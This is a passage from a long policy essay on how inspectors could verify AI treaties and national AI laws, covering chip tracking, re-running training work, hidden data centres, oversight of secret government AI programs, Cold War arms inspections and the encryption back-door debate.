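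New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the essential printing machines. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to its data centre. Existing chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

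### Recording what the chips do

Inspectors who know where a chip is also need to know what it computes, and one option is for the chip to record this itself. Many chips have secure boot, which prevents them from starting up with unapproved basic software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. This would be the most exact record, but inspectors would have to trust a chip that the other country operates and may have designed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives reasons to doubt that chips are secure enough. In 2020, for example, a graduate student used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module. If existing chips proved insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

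Separate devices could monitor the chips instead. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips for inspectors to compare with the declared job. The most thorough taps would require redesigned networking hardware, and taps are of little use if the data is encrypted and inspectors lack the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without requiring a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out whether the record matched the declared job and whether that job broke the rule.

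Power meters and similar sensors are simpler but less precise. Training a model and answering users' questions draw power in different patterns, but a state could disguise training by running it, say, 20% slower. Inspectors could make this harder by reading the code of an approved job while measuring its power use, then watching for departures from that pattern.

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing them into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to users but not the constant updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. A pod of 128 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations. Inspectors could check the cables without reading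 any code. But the limit would hamper services that send images or video, and it would fail if developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors could test a declaration by repeating parts of the work. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Inspectors would pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, load the earlier one, run the declared code on the declared data and check whether the result matches the later one. The developer would have to hand over digital fingerprints of all the checkpoints before the selection, or it could alter the chosen ones. For models already in use, inspectors could repeat a sample of users' requests.

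Suppose a share f of the declared segments is false and inspectors re-run n segments at random. The chance that any one of them is honest is 1 − f, so the chance that all n are honest is (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1% and n is 300, this comes to about 95%.

An f of around 1% is realistic for a large developer, because a training run of 10^26 operations would use about 0.8% of the yearly capacity of a company with a million chips. If the company declared that run as something else, 300 re-runs would have a 91% chance of exposing it. If each segment takes 10,000 chip-hours, which is six minutes of work for 100,000 chips, the 300 re-runs would use 3 million chip-hours and cost about $6 million at $2 per chip-hour.

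The formula assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposed it only half the time, the 95% chance of detection would fall to 78%. Honest work can also fail the test, because chips that repeat a calculation sometimes get slightly different results. If 1% of honest segments failed to match, an honest developer would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 re-runs. Inspectors would therefore have to investigate a mismatch before accusing anyone.

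A developer could also make f very small by splicing together parts of two real training runs, so that only the segment at the join was false. If one segment in 100,000 were false, re-running 300 segments would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends tests that need little computation on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. A developer might also submit "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the data. Inspectors could make this much harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order for the data. But a fixed random order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. By 2025, researchers had run only limited experiments on these defences.

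### How could inspectors get an answer without seeing the weights?

To re-run a developer's work, inspectors need its weights, code and data, which no government would want to hand to a rival. Some AI chips have a feature called Confidential Computing that lets inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. Both sides first agree on a checking program and read its code. The developer then supplies encrypted weights, and the inspectors supply encrypted test questions. The chip decrypts them only for the agreed program, runs the test and signs the result. Inspectors learn whether the model passed, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't prepare the model for them. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. However, the method is secure against a hostile state only if that state can't break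 the chip's protections.

The two countries could also build a small "trusted cluster" that they guard together. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers, so they would know the results were genuine. The inspected country would control the room housing the computers, block wireless signals, search people on their way out and let only the agreed answer leave. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, whereas two terabytes of weights contain 16 trillion, so inspectors couldn't realistically steal a model this way.

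Secrets are harder to protect when inspectors need to follow up on an odd result, because each new answer reveals a little more. An AI auditor might help, since both sides could erase its memory afterwards. They would first have to agree that it was competent and that neither of them had tampered with it.

The same equipment could run the safety tests that the treaty requires. A fingerprint of the weights would confirm that the tested model was the one the developer had trained and was using. Inspectors could then be sure that the model had passed, but they could only conclude that it was safe if the tests were good enough.

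### The chips nobody declared

Re-running declared work cannot reveal undeclared chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips, reports honestly on all of them, and hides another 100,000 in a tunnel. Every declared segment is true, so inspectors would find no false ones whether they re-ran 300 segments or 3 million. The hidden chips could finish a banned training run in 29 days.

Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The table shows what might reveal a hidden site and how quickly the site could break the rule. The last column assumes that training efficiency triples every year, so after two years a developer needs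 a ninth of the compute to build an equally capable model.

| Hidden chips | What might reveal the site | Time to perform 10^26 operations | Time to train an equally capable model two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts of power and cooling | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | 290 days | 32 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a supermarket or hospital | 8 years | 11 months |
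| 100 | Very little, since they fit in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 9 years |

Inspectors would have to limit a cheating country to about 1,000 hidden chips to make a banned training run a hundred times slower than it would be on 100,000. Satellites can reliably spot only sites with at least ten times that many chips, even if the country makes no effort to hide them. If the country does try to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. A country could also spread its training over several smaller sites. For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory and relying much less on searches for secret data centres.

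### What if training keeps getting cheaper?

As training takes less compute, every check based on compute becomes weaker, including checks on declared chips. If training efficiency tripled each year for two years, a model that once took 0.8% of a company's annual compute would take 0.09%. The chance of exposing it with 300 re-runs would fall from 91% to 23%, and inspectors would need about 3,400 re-runs to raise that chance above 95%.

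Countries could lower the treaty's threshold to keep up. The ban would then cover more dangerous models, but it would be far harder to enforce because countries would have to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposed treaties with thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A hidden container of 100 chips could reach the lowest threshold in 290 days, while reaching the highest in that time would take 100,000 chips.

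*Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that no limit on compute can hold indefinitely. On this view, inspections would let governments learn of dangerous abilities early and give them time to prepare defences before those abilities spread. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production or expensive research on algorithms.

### Checks on research and the people who do it

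Research restrictions would target the main cause of falling training costs, but they would be harder for inspectors to check than a limit on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips.

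Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 ways to check such restrictions or support them. Full-time auditors could work inside the main AI organisations, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. An AI system could read all of an organisation's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure the system received all the code and nobody could trick it. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could issue search warrants for suspected secret projects.

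Inspectors could also review the code for every training run on declared chips and look for methods unknown before the treaty. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on eight hidden chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to make full use of it. If most large clusters were under inspection, the team would have to reveal the algorithm to inspectors or do without those clusters. The review wouldn't stop a state that had a large hidden cluster.

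Interviews are useful because large AI projects have involved many people. The published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of giving away a secret project in an interview, the chance that at least one would do so would be 95%. For a team of 30, it would be 26%. A state would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the true chances could be much lower. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so inspectors will have fewer to question.

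### Which checks could inspectors use now?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups its main methods into six layers, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. Three of the layers rely on people and need little new technology. The other three are technical and still need research.

| Layer | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept by the chips | Needs research and perhaps new chips | The inspected country may have tampered with the chips |
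| Network taps | Needs research; the best versions need new hardware | Encryption, and the difficulty of interpreting the data |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with re-runs | Needs research and trusted clusters | Imprecise measurements and faked work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Could start soon | People may lie convincingly |
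| National intelligence | Already in use for other treaties | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Progress on the technical layers looks slow. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure on-chip checks were at least two years away. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still cited an assessment that these checks had low technological readiness and no working prototypes. A quicker option might be to enclose existing chips in a sealed box that contains a small monitoring processor and would destroy the chips if anyone opened it. The 2024 paper estimated that the box would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

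Combining layers would help if they failed for different reasons. Three independent layers that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 88% chance. But a small, loyal team would defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes, so the layers available soonest are not fully independent.

If a treaty took effect next year, inspectors could count declared chips, watch them with cameras, restrict some of their connections and interview staff. They could also re-run some work, but probably not in a way that would satisfy two governments that expected each other to cheat.

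### Who would send the inspectors?

The countries could inspect each other or give the job to an international body. A neutral body would have less reason to steal secrets, but it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency gradually from the existing network of national AI safety institutes. It would begin by testing models, then develop common safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them, and only later try out data centre inspections. To give countries a reason to join, it would also promote research and share the benefits of AI.

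Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. The United States and China held talks on AI in September 2026, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). According to China's account of that month's summit, the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The leaders still disagreed in public when they met again in Shenzhen in November, judging by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

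After that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Counting chips and re-running training would do little to verify this agreement, because it concerns how armed forces use AI, not how developers build it.

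Britain's proposal comes closer to inspection. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The announcement does not say whether those experts could insist on access. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them evaluations by the AI Security Institute. The institute is also due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the effort needs the support of the United States and China.

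Some of the groundwork could begin before a treaty. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe methods that the US government, exporters or accredited auditors could put in place in about a year to check where exported chips are, who is using them and for what. They think the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement. The methods would help the US government learn more about chips abroad, but they wouldn't give the Chinese government the information about chips in American data centres that it would surely demand before accepting limits of its own.

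## Who could inspect a government's own AI program?

A treaty on training runs would have to cover models built by governments as well as those built by companies. Otherwise a state could move a banned run to a military base. National laws have the same weakness, because the officials who would inspect private developers usually have no power over the army or intelligence services.

### Where the laws stop

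The EU AI Act's *Article 2*, as amended in 2026, excludes AI systems that organisations market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) points out that because of the word "exclusively", the maker of such a system has to comply with the Act if police use it too. The exclusion covers AI systems but doesn't mention the general-purpose models underneath them, so a company that sells a model to the public still has to give the Commission documents about it, even if an army is among its customers. But a model that a defence ministry trained for its own use would probably fall outside the Act altogether, because developers' duties begin when they put a model on the market.

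Verfassungsblog argues that the exclusion conflicts with a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which confined the national security exception to activities that governments carry out without private companies. A court might therefore narrow the exclusion where a contractor is involved. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has a similar exception. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the same gap, since it doesn't require its five nuclear-armed members to open their weapons programs to inspectors.

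The July FRONTIER text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025) has the same exclusion. If the Pentagon lawfully used a company's model in a weapon, the company could argue that its auditor had no right to assess the risk that operators would lose control of it. FRONTIER also applies only to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and a federal agency that trained a model for its own use could say it was not engaged in such commerce.

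### When the state becomes the developer

The Pentagon already runs commercial frontier models on classified networks, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic had wanted its contract to restrict mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes" and turned to other suppliers. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic. Some models on its unclassified platform are tuned for government use, so tests of the public versions wouldn't cover them.

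Governments could go further and own the developers. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for this, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes it. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of part-ownership would strengthen public oversight. Shares might give officials a seat on the board, but they would also give the government a financial reason not to halt a profitable model. Belfield prefers a joint project between the United States, its allies and companies, which would train frontier models at heavily secured sites. The allies could at least watch each other, though all would want the project to succeed.

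If the federal government took over a developer that FRONTIER covered, the auditor could lose its right to enter even if the staff, chips and models stayed the same. The government would also be checking itself. The United States did this with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

The Pentagon now has a similar overlap. Its chief AI officer, who oversees responsible use, used to report to the deputy secretary of defense. Since August 2025 the AI officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by GAO, Congress's auditor. That under secretary, Emil Michael, is in charge of moving the military to new models, and the White House task force also chose him to design incident reporting for the industry.

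### Who checks secret programs in Washington?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to the records of every federal agency and can usually sue to get them. But according to *Observations on GAO Access to Information on CIA Programs and Activities* (Hinton, 2001), GAO can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and the White House can block suits over some internal deliberations and law enforcement files.

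In practice the CIA has refused much more than that. GAO stopped auditing it in 1962 because the agency wouldn't give auditors the access they needed, and it had not resumed by 2001. The CIA readily briefed GAO staff on foreign threats but turned them away when it thought a question implied oversight. Secrecy wasn't the main reason, since many of the staff had high-level clearances. The CIA also declined to give basic information on the number and nature of its classified computer systems, and an AI inspection would have to start with roughly that information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO* describes a later directive that told the agencies to cooperate "to the fullest extent possible", with exceptions for core intelligence work.

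GAO has done better at the Pentagon, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The office in charge of responsible AI use had filled only three of its ten posts by then, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, adds that projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines. But GAO can only recommend changes, and it had to suggest that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations. Its review also dealt mostly with guidance, staffing and responsibilities, rather than with testing whether a model is dangerous.

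Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine. The CIA's inspector general can see the agency's records and question its staff, but the director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests. The director must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. In 2004 the inspector general reported that CIA interrogators had gone beyond their approved methods, in one case by threatening a prisoner with a power drill. This was a success for internal inspection because the program was still running and secret. However, inspectors general are vulnerable because the president can dismiss them. President Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

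The Senate and House intelligence committees can subpoena documents, and the law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed". The president can still claim executive privilege, or tell only eight congressional leaders about the most sensitive covert actions. The Senate committee spent more than five years studying the CIA's interrogations and read more than six million pages of records. It concluded in 2014 that the agency had misled Congress and the White House. The White House had withheld about 9,400 documents, and CIA staff had searched computers that the committee's investigators were using. The committee learned most of what had happened, but it began the study only after the program had ended, and AI changes a great deal in five years.

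The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board may be a better precedent for AI. Congress created it in 1988 because the Energy Department had been policing the safety of its own weapons plants. The board has technical staff with clearances and keeps some of them at the main sites. It can't order a plant to change anything, but the energy secretary must respond publicly to its recommendations. When the department restricted the board's access in 2018, Congress wrote a right to "prompt and unfettered access" into the law the following year. Unlike a congressional committee, a board like this could employ people who know how to test an AI model.

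### Britain's committee and commissioner

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies and can require information from them. According to the official notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, only a secretary of state can refuse, whereas agency heads could also refuse under the previous law. A minister may withhold sensitive information on national security grounds, or anything the minister could properly keep from an ordinary Commons committee. The Intelligence and Security Committee also acknowledges that it may have no right to demand information on current operations, although ministers have often agreed to provide it. A minister could perhaps call a training run a current operation, and the committee might then learn about the model only after the agency had started using it.

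In 2018 the committee reported 232 cases in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that those services were mistreating a detainee. It ended the inquiry early because the government wouldn't let it question the officers it had asked for.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has stronger rights than the committee but a narrower remit. The commissioner's office (IPCO) oversees how more than 600 public authorities, including the intelligence services, use powers such as interception, according to a ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2025). Officials must give the commissioner the documents and technical help an inspection needs, and ministers have no general veto like the one they have over the committee. But the prime minister can keep material out of the published report.

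The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers* describes a review which found that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully kept some confidential lawyer-client material. For years, inspectors missed a bigger problem, which was that MI5 stored intercepted data on a system where it couldn't be sure of deleting it on time. MI5 told the commissioner only in 2019, long after its own staff had noticed.

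IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2024 Annual Report* shows that AI is already part of this work. The commissioner could probably examine a model that an agency trained on intercepted messages, but a model that the Ministry of Defence trained to plan battles would be outside the commissioner's remit. It would probably be outside the committee's remit too, unless the model belonged to Defence Intelligence.

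### Soviet inspectors in Utah

Domestic inspectors can reassure a country's own legislature, but a rival government has little reason to believe them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this by admitting each other's inspectors to military sites.

In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. They had destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants, day and night. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets to Magna in Utah. Votkinsk had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. The inspectors checked vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, but didn't enter the workshops. They X-rayed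 part of the contents and could have up to eight missile canisters a year opened.

The INF inspections ended in May 2001, when their 13-year term ran out. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspectors at Votkinsk might well have missed that weapon, because the plant made ballistic missiles.

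New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and gave it 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles, so even a small quota made cheating risky.

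New START's inspection procedures worked for nine years but did not survive the breakdown in relations between the United States and Russia. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

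### What would carry over to a classified AI program?

Both governments accepted these visits because each got the same rights, the weapons were easy to count, and the questions were narrow. An inspector could find out how many warheads a missile carried without learning how to build one. A secret AI program has some of these features.

| | Missiles | Classified AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Two large arsenals and equal inspection rights | Harder if one country is well ahead and has more to reveal |
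| Counting | Missiles and warheads | Chips, but not copies of the weights |
| Question | "How many warheads are on this missile?" | "Did this site exceed the training limit?" is narrow; "Is this model safe?" is not |
| Leaving the site | A missile weighing tens of tonnes needs a truck or train | Weights can leave by cable or on a portable drive |

Inspectors at the gate of a military data centre could watch chips enter and leave, much as inspectors watched missiles at Votkinsk. To find out what the chips were used for, they would need verification methods that researchers are still developing.

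The most serious objection is that no state would let a rival near its most valuable software. A foreign inspector could take a model's weights home, which is impossible with a missile. Even without the weights, a rival might learn how to make a military model fail or where to aim a missile. The history of nuclear inspections partly supports this objection. The United States and Russia have let each other count warheads on deployed missiles, but no treaty has let them count the warheads in each other's storage bunkers.

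The same record also shows that governments will let a rival stand within metres of a live nuclear weapon if a cover hides the sensitive part. The equivalent for AI would be counting chips from outside, or using jointly guarded computers that return only a yes or no. The objection is therefore decisive against giving foreign inspectors the weights, but much weaker against letting them count hardware at declared sites. A government would still have to admit that the site exists, which it may be unwilling to do for its most secret program.

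To judge whether a military model was safe and whether its operators followed their own rules, inspectors would need clearances and access to the model, not just a count of the hardware. For now, those inspectors would have to come from the country that owns the model. A government with a good domestic inspectorate could therefore know that its program was safe and still be unable to prove it to a rival.

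## Do the arguments against encryption back doors apply to AI developers?

Every inspection scheme, domestic or foreign, gives someone new a way into systems that a developer is trying to keep closed. Police and intelligence agencies have repeatedly asked for something similar called exceptional access, a built-in way for them to read encrypted data, and computer security experts have objected to it for more than thirty years. Critics call it a back door because they expect criminals and foreign spies to use it too. If they are right, and AI inspections are similar enough to exceptional access, a law meant to make AI safer could help someone steal a model.

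### From the Clipper chip to Apple's iCloud

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In April 1993 the Clinton administration authorised the Clipper chip, a device developed by the National Security Agency to encrypt telephone calls, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2005). The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. A timeline by EPIC, a privacy group, lists NIST and the Treasury as the planned keyholders. The digital rights group EFF recalls that the White House promised officials would use the keys only with legal authorisation.

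In May 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way to use Clipper's encryption while preventing the government from recovering the key. The think tank New America calls this the "final death blow". Other causes probably mattered too. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists several that scholars have proposed, including constitutional challenges and companies' fear that escrow would limit their growth abroad. Clipper had failed by 1996, though the US government pressed for other kinds of escrow until 2000.

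The next famous confrontation was over an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI couldn't unlock it, and in February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI keep guessing the passcode without the phone erasing its data. Apple refused, arguing that the same software could open other iPhones and that other governments would ask for it. In late March the FBI dropped the case because an outside company had found a way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force Apple to weaken its product. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that an FBI unit had started asking outside companies for help only shortly before prosecutors went to court.

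Britain's dispute with Apple is still in court. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help investigators. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read that data even under a court order. Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain in February 2025 after receiving a notice, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

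That August, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But the Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new order as limited to British users. Apple challenged the order in July 2026 before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears some national security cases.

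On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, although the government had argued that even confirming this would damage national security. The tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and the main hearing should take place in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November new users in Britain still couldn't turn the feature on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

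### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

The best-known case against exceptional access is *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Its 15 authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of modern encryption, and many of the group had criticised key escrow in 1997. They argue that nobody knows how to guarantee access for the police without creating serious risks for everyone else. They don't object to court-ordered surveillance itself. Their argument has three main steps.

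It first argues that an access feature would make a product more complex, and that each new feature can interact with the others to create flaws. An access feature would also be hard to test because officials would mostly use it in secret. When the National Security Agency examined telephone switches built to meet governments' wiretapping requirements, it found security problems in every one submitted to it. Exceptional access would also reverse some good security practices. Many services now delete each key immediately after use, so a thief who breaks in can't read old messages. To let the police read a year of past messages, a service would have to keep them readable, and a thief could then read them too.

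Whoever holds keys that open everyone's data becomes a concentrated target, because an attacker who steals the keys once can open all of it. Security engineers normally protect such keys by storing them offline or splitting them among several people. Abelson and colleagues argue that this would be impractical for back-door keys because the police want rapid access.

Finally, other governments will want the same access as the first. If a British company makes a messaging app that people use in China, must it give the Chinese police access? Somebody would have to decide which countries respect the rule of law enough to qualify, and companies would have to check requests from thousands of police forces. Abelson and colleagues consider these legal problems perhaps the greatest obstacle to back doors.

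They compare exceptional access to a requirement that every aircraft be controllable from the ground. This would be useful in a hijacking, but few people would want to fly in a plane that a stranger could take over. They acknowledge that many companies already keep spare keys to their employees' laptops, and that such arrangements work "tolerably well" inside a company or a well-regulated industry in a single country. But they doubt that the same arrangements could work for millions of products around the world.

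### When spies used the wiretapping system

Intruders used wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 phones, including those of the Greek prime minister and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. The tapping began around the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics and continued until March 2005, according to Prevelakis and Spinellis in *The Athens Affair*. Vodafone's supplier had included the basic functions in a routine upgrade, although the company hadn't bought a wiretapping system. The upgrade lacked the management software that would have helped Vodafone notice unauthorised taps.

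Vodafone Greece investigated only because some text messages had failed to arrive. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million in December 2006. Nobody had identified the culprits when Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, but The Intercept (2015) later reported that the CIA and the NSA had been involved. The intruders were unusually skilled and may have had inside help, so a typical criminal probably could not have done the same. But they were able to exploit a powerful access tool that its owner wasn't using or checking.

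The second case is much larger. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA (2024) announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. The group, known as Salt Typhoon, had reached around 80 providers in the United States and abroad. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, American officials responded by recommending that people use encrypted communications.

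Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hack of US phone companies, is mixed evidence against back doors. Critics often cite it as proof that they were right, because a 1994 US law requires phone companies to build their networks so that officials can carry out wiretaps. But Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) quotes a senior FBI official who said that the wiretap systems were one of several targets and not always the way in. At two companies, the hackers were already elsewhere in the network before they moved to those systems. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government had heard about general weaknesses in the networks four years earlier. The hackers could therefore have done a lot of harm without any wiretapping law. Still, the law did give them a list worth stealing, because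 a spy who learns whom the FBI is watching can warn them.

In February 2026 the FBI found suspicious activity in its own system for storing surveillance data. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026), intruders got in through a third party and probably saw the phone numbers of people under surveillance. Investigators suspect China but haven't publicly confirmed it. An agency that inspects AI developers would hold different secrets, but it too would keep them in one place that foreign spies know about.

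Security rules can also weaken after access becomes permanent. The US telecommunications regulator introduced safeguards in response to Salt Typhoon and later withdrew them, while the wiretapping requirement remains mandatory. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bill that would offer companies best practices and independent certification but would not require them to adopt either.

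### The case for lawful search

Supporters of exceptional access compare it to powers that most people already accept. A British government spokesperson told Martin that judges can already let investigators into a criminal's house, car or parcels, and that the same should apply online. Supporters argue that a company shouldn't be able to design its product so that no court can reach evidence of terrorism or child abuse, and that elected governments and judges should make that decision. The spokesperson added that the government never has direct access to a company's systems or data, which would mean that the company opens the files itself.

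The police have sometimes exaggerated how much encryption would hinder them. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of its wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. Abelson and colleagues point out that surveillance became more effective. The FBI also got into the San Bernardino phone without Apple's help. But hacking works only on some devices, and it isn't obviously safer than a back door, because it gives the police a reason to keep quiet about flaws that the manufacturer could otherwise repair.

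In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine declined to recommend for or against exceptional access. Instead, it proposed eight questions to ask about any specific plan, covering its effectiveness, its effects on security, privacy and commerce, its cost, its legality, its international consequences and how well anyone could oversee it. These questions make it harder to defend or reject access as a general principle without saying how it would work.

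In 2019 a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment and Princeton University went a little further. Its members included former senior officials and Susan Landau, who co-wrote *Keys under doormats*. They rejected both the idea that society should stop looking for ways to gain access and the idea that the police can't protect the public without access to everything. They suggested limiting the discussion to phones the police had already seized and setting aside messages in transit. Officers would need to have each phone in hand to search it, so they couldn't secretly search phones en masse. The group didn't endorse a design and said there might be no acceptable one even for phones. Its idea of limiting access by requiring physical presence applies fairly naturally to an AI developer's offices.

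### Where AI inspection resembles a back door

A government copy of a model's weights would be much like an escrowed key. If a thief got the copy, the developer's own security would no longer matter. The loss would be worse in one respect, because a company can replace a stolen key to protect its future messages, but nobody can recall stolen weights.

The risk grows with the number of copies. Suppose k organisations, including the developer, each hold a copy, and each has a 1% chance per year of a breach, independent of the others. The chance that all of them stay secure for a year is 0.99^k, so the chance of at least one breach is:

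1 − 0.99^k

| Holders of a copy | Chance of a breach in one year | Chance of a breach in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22% |
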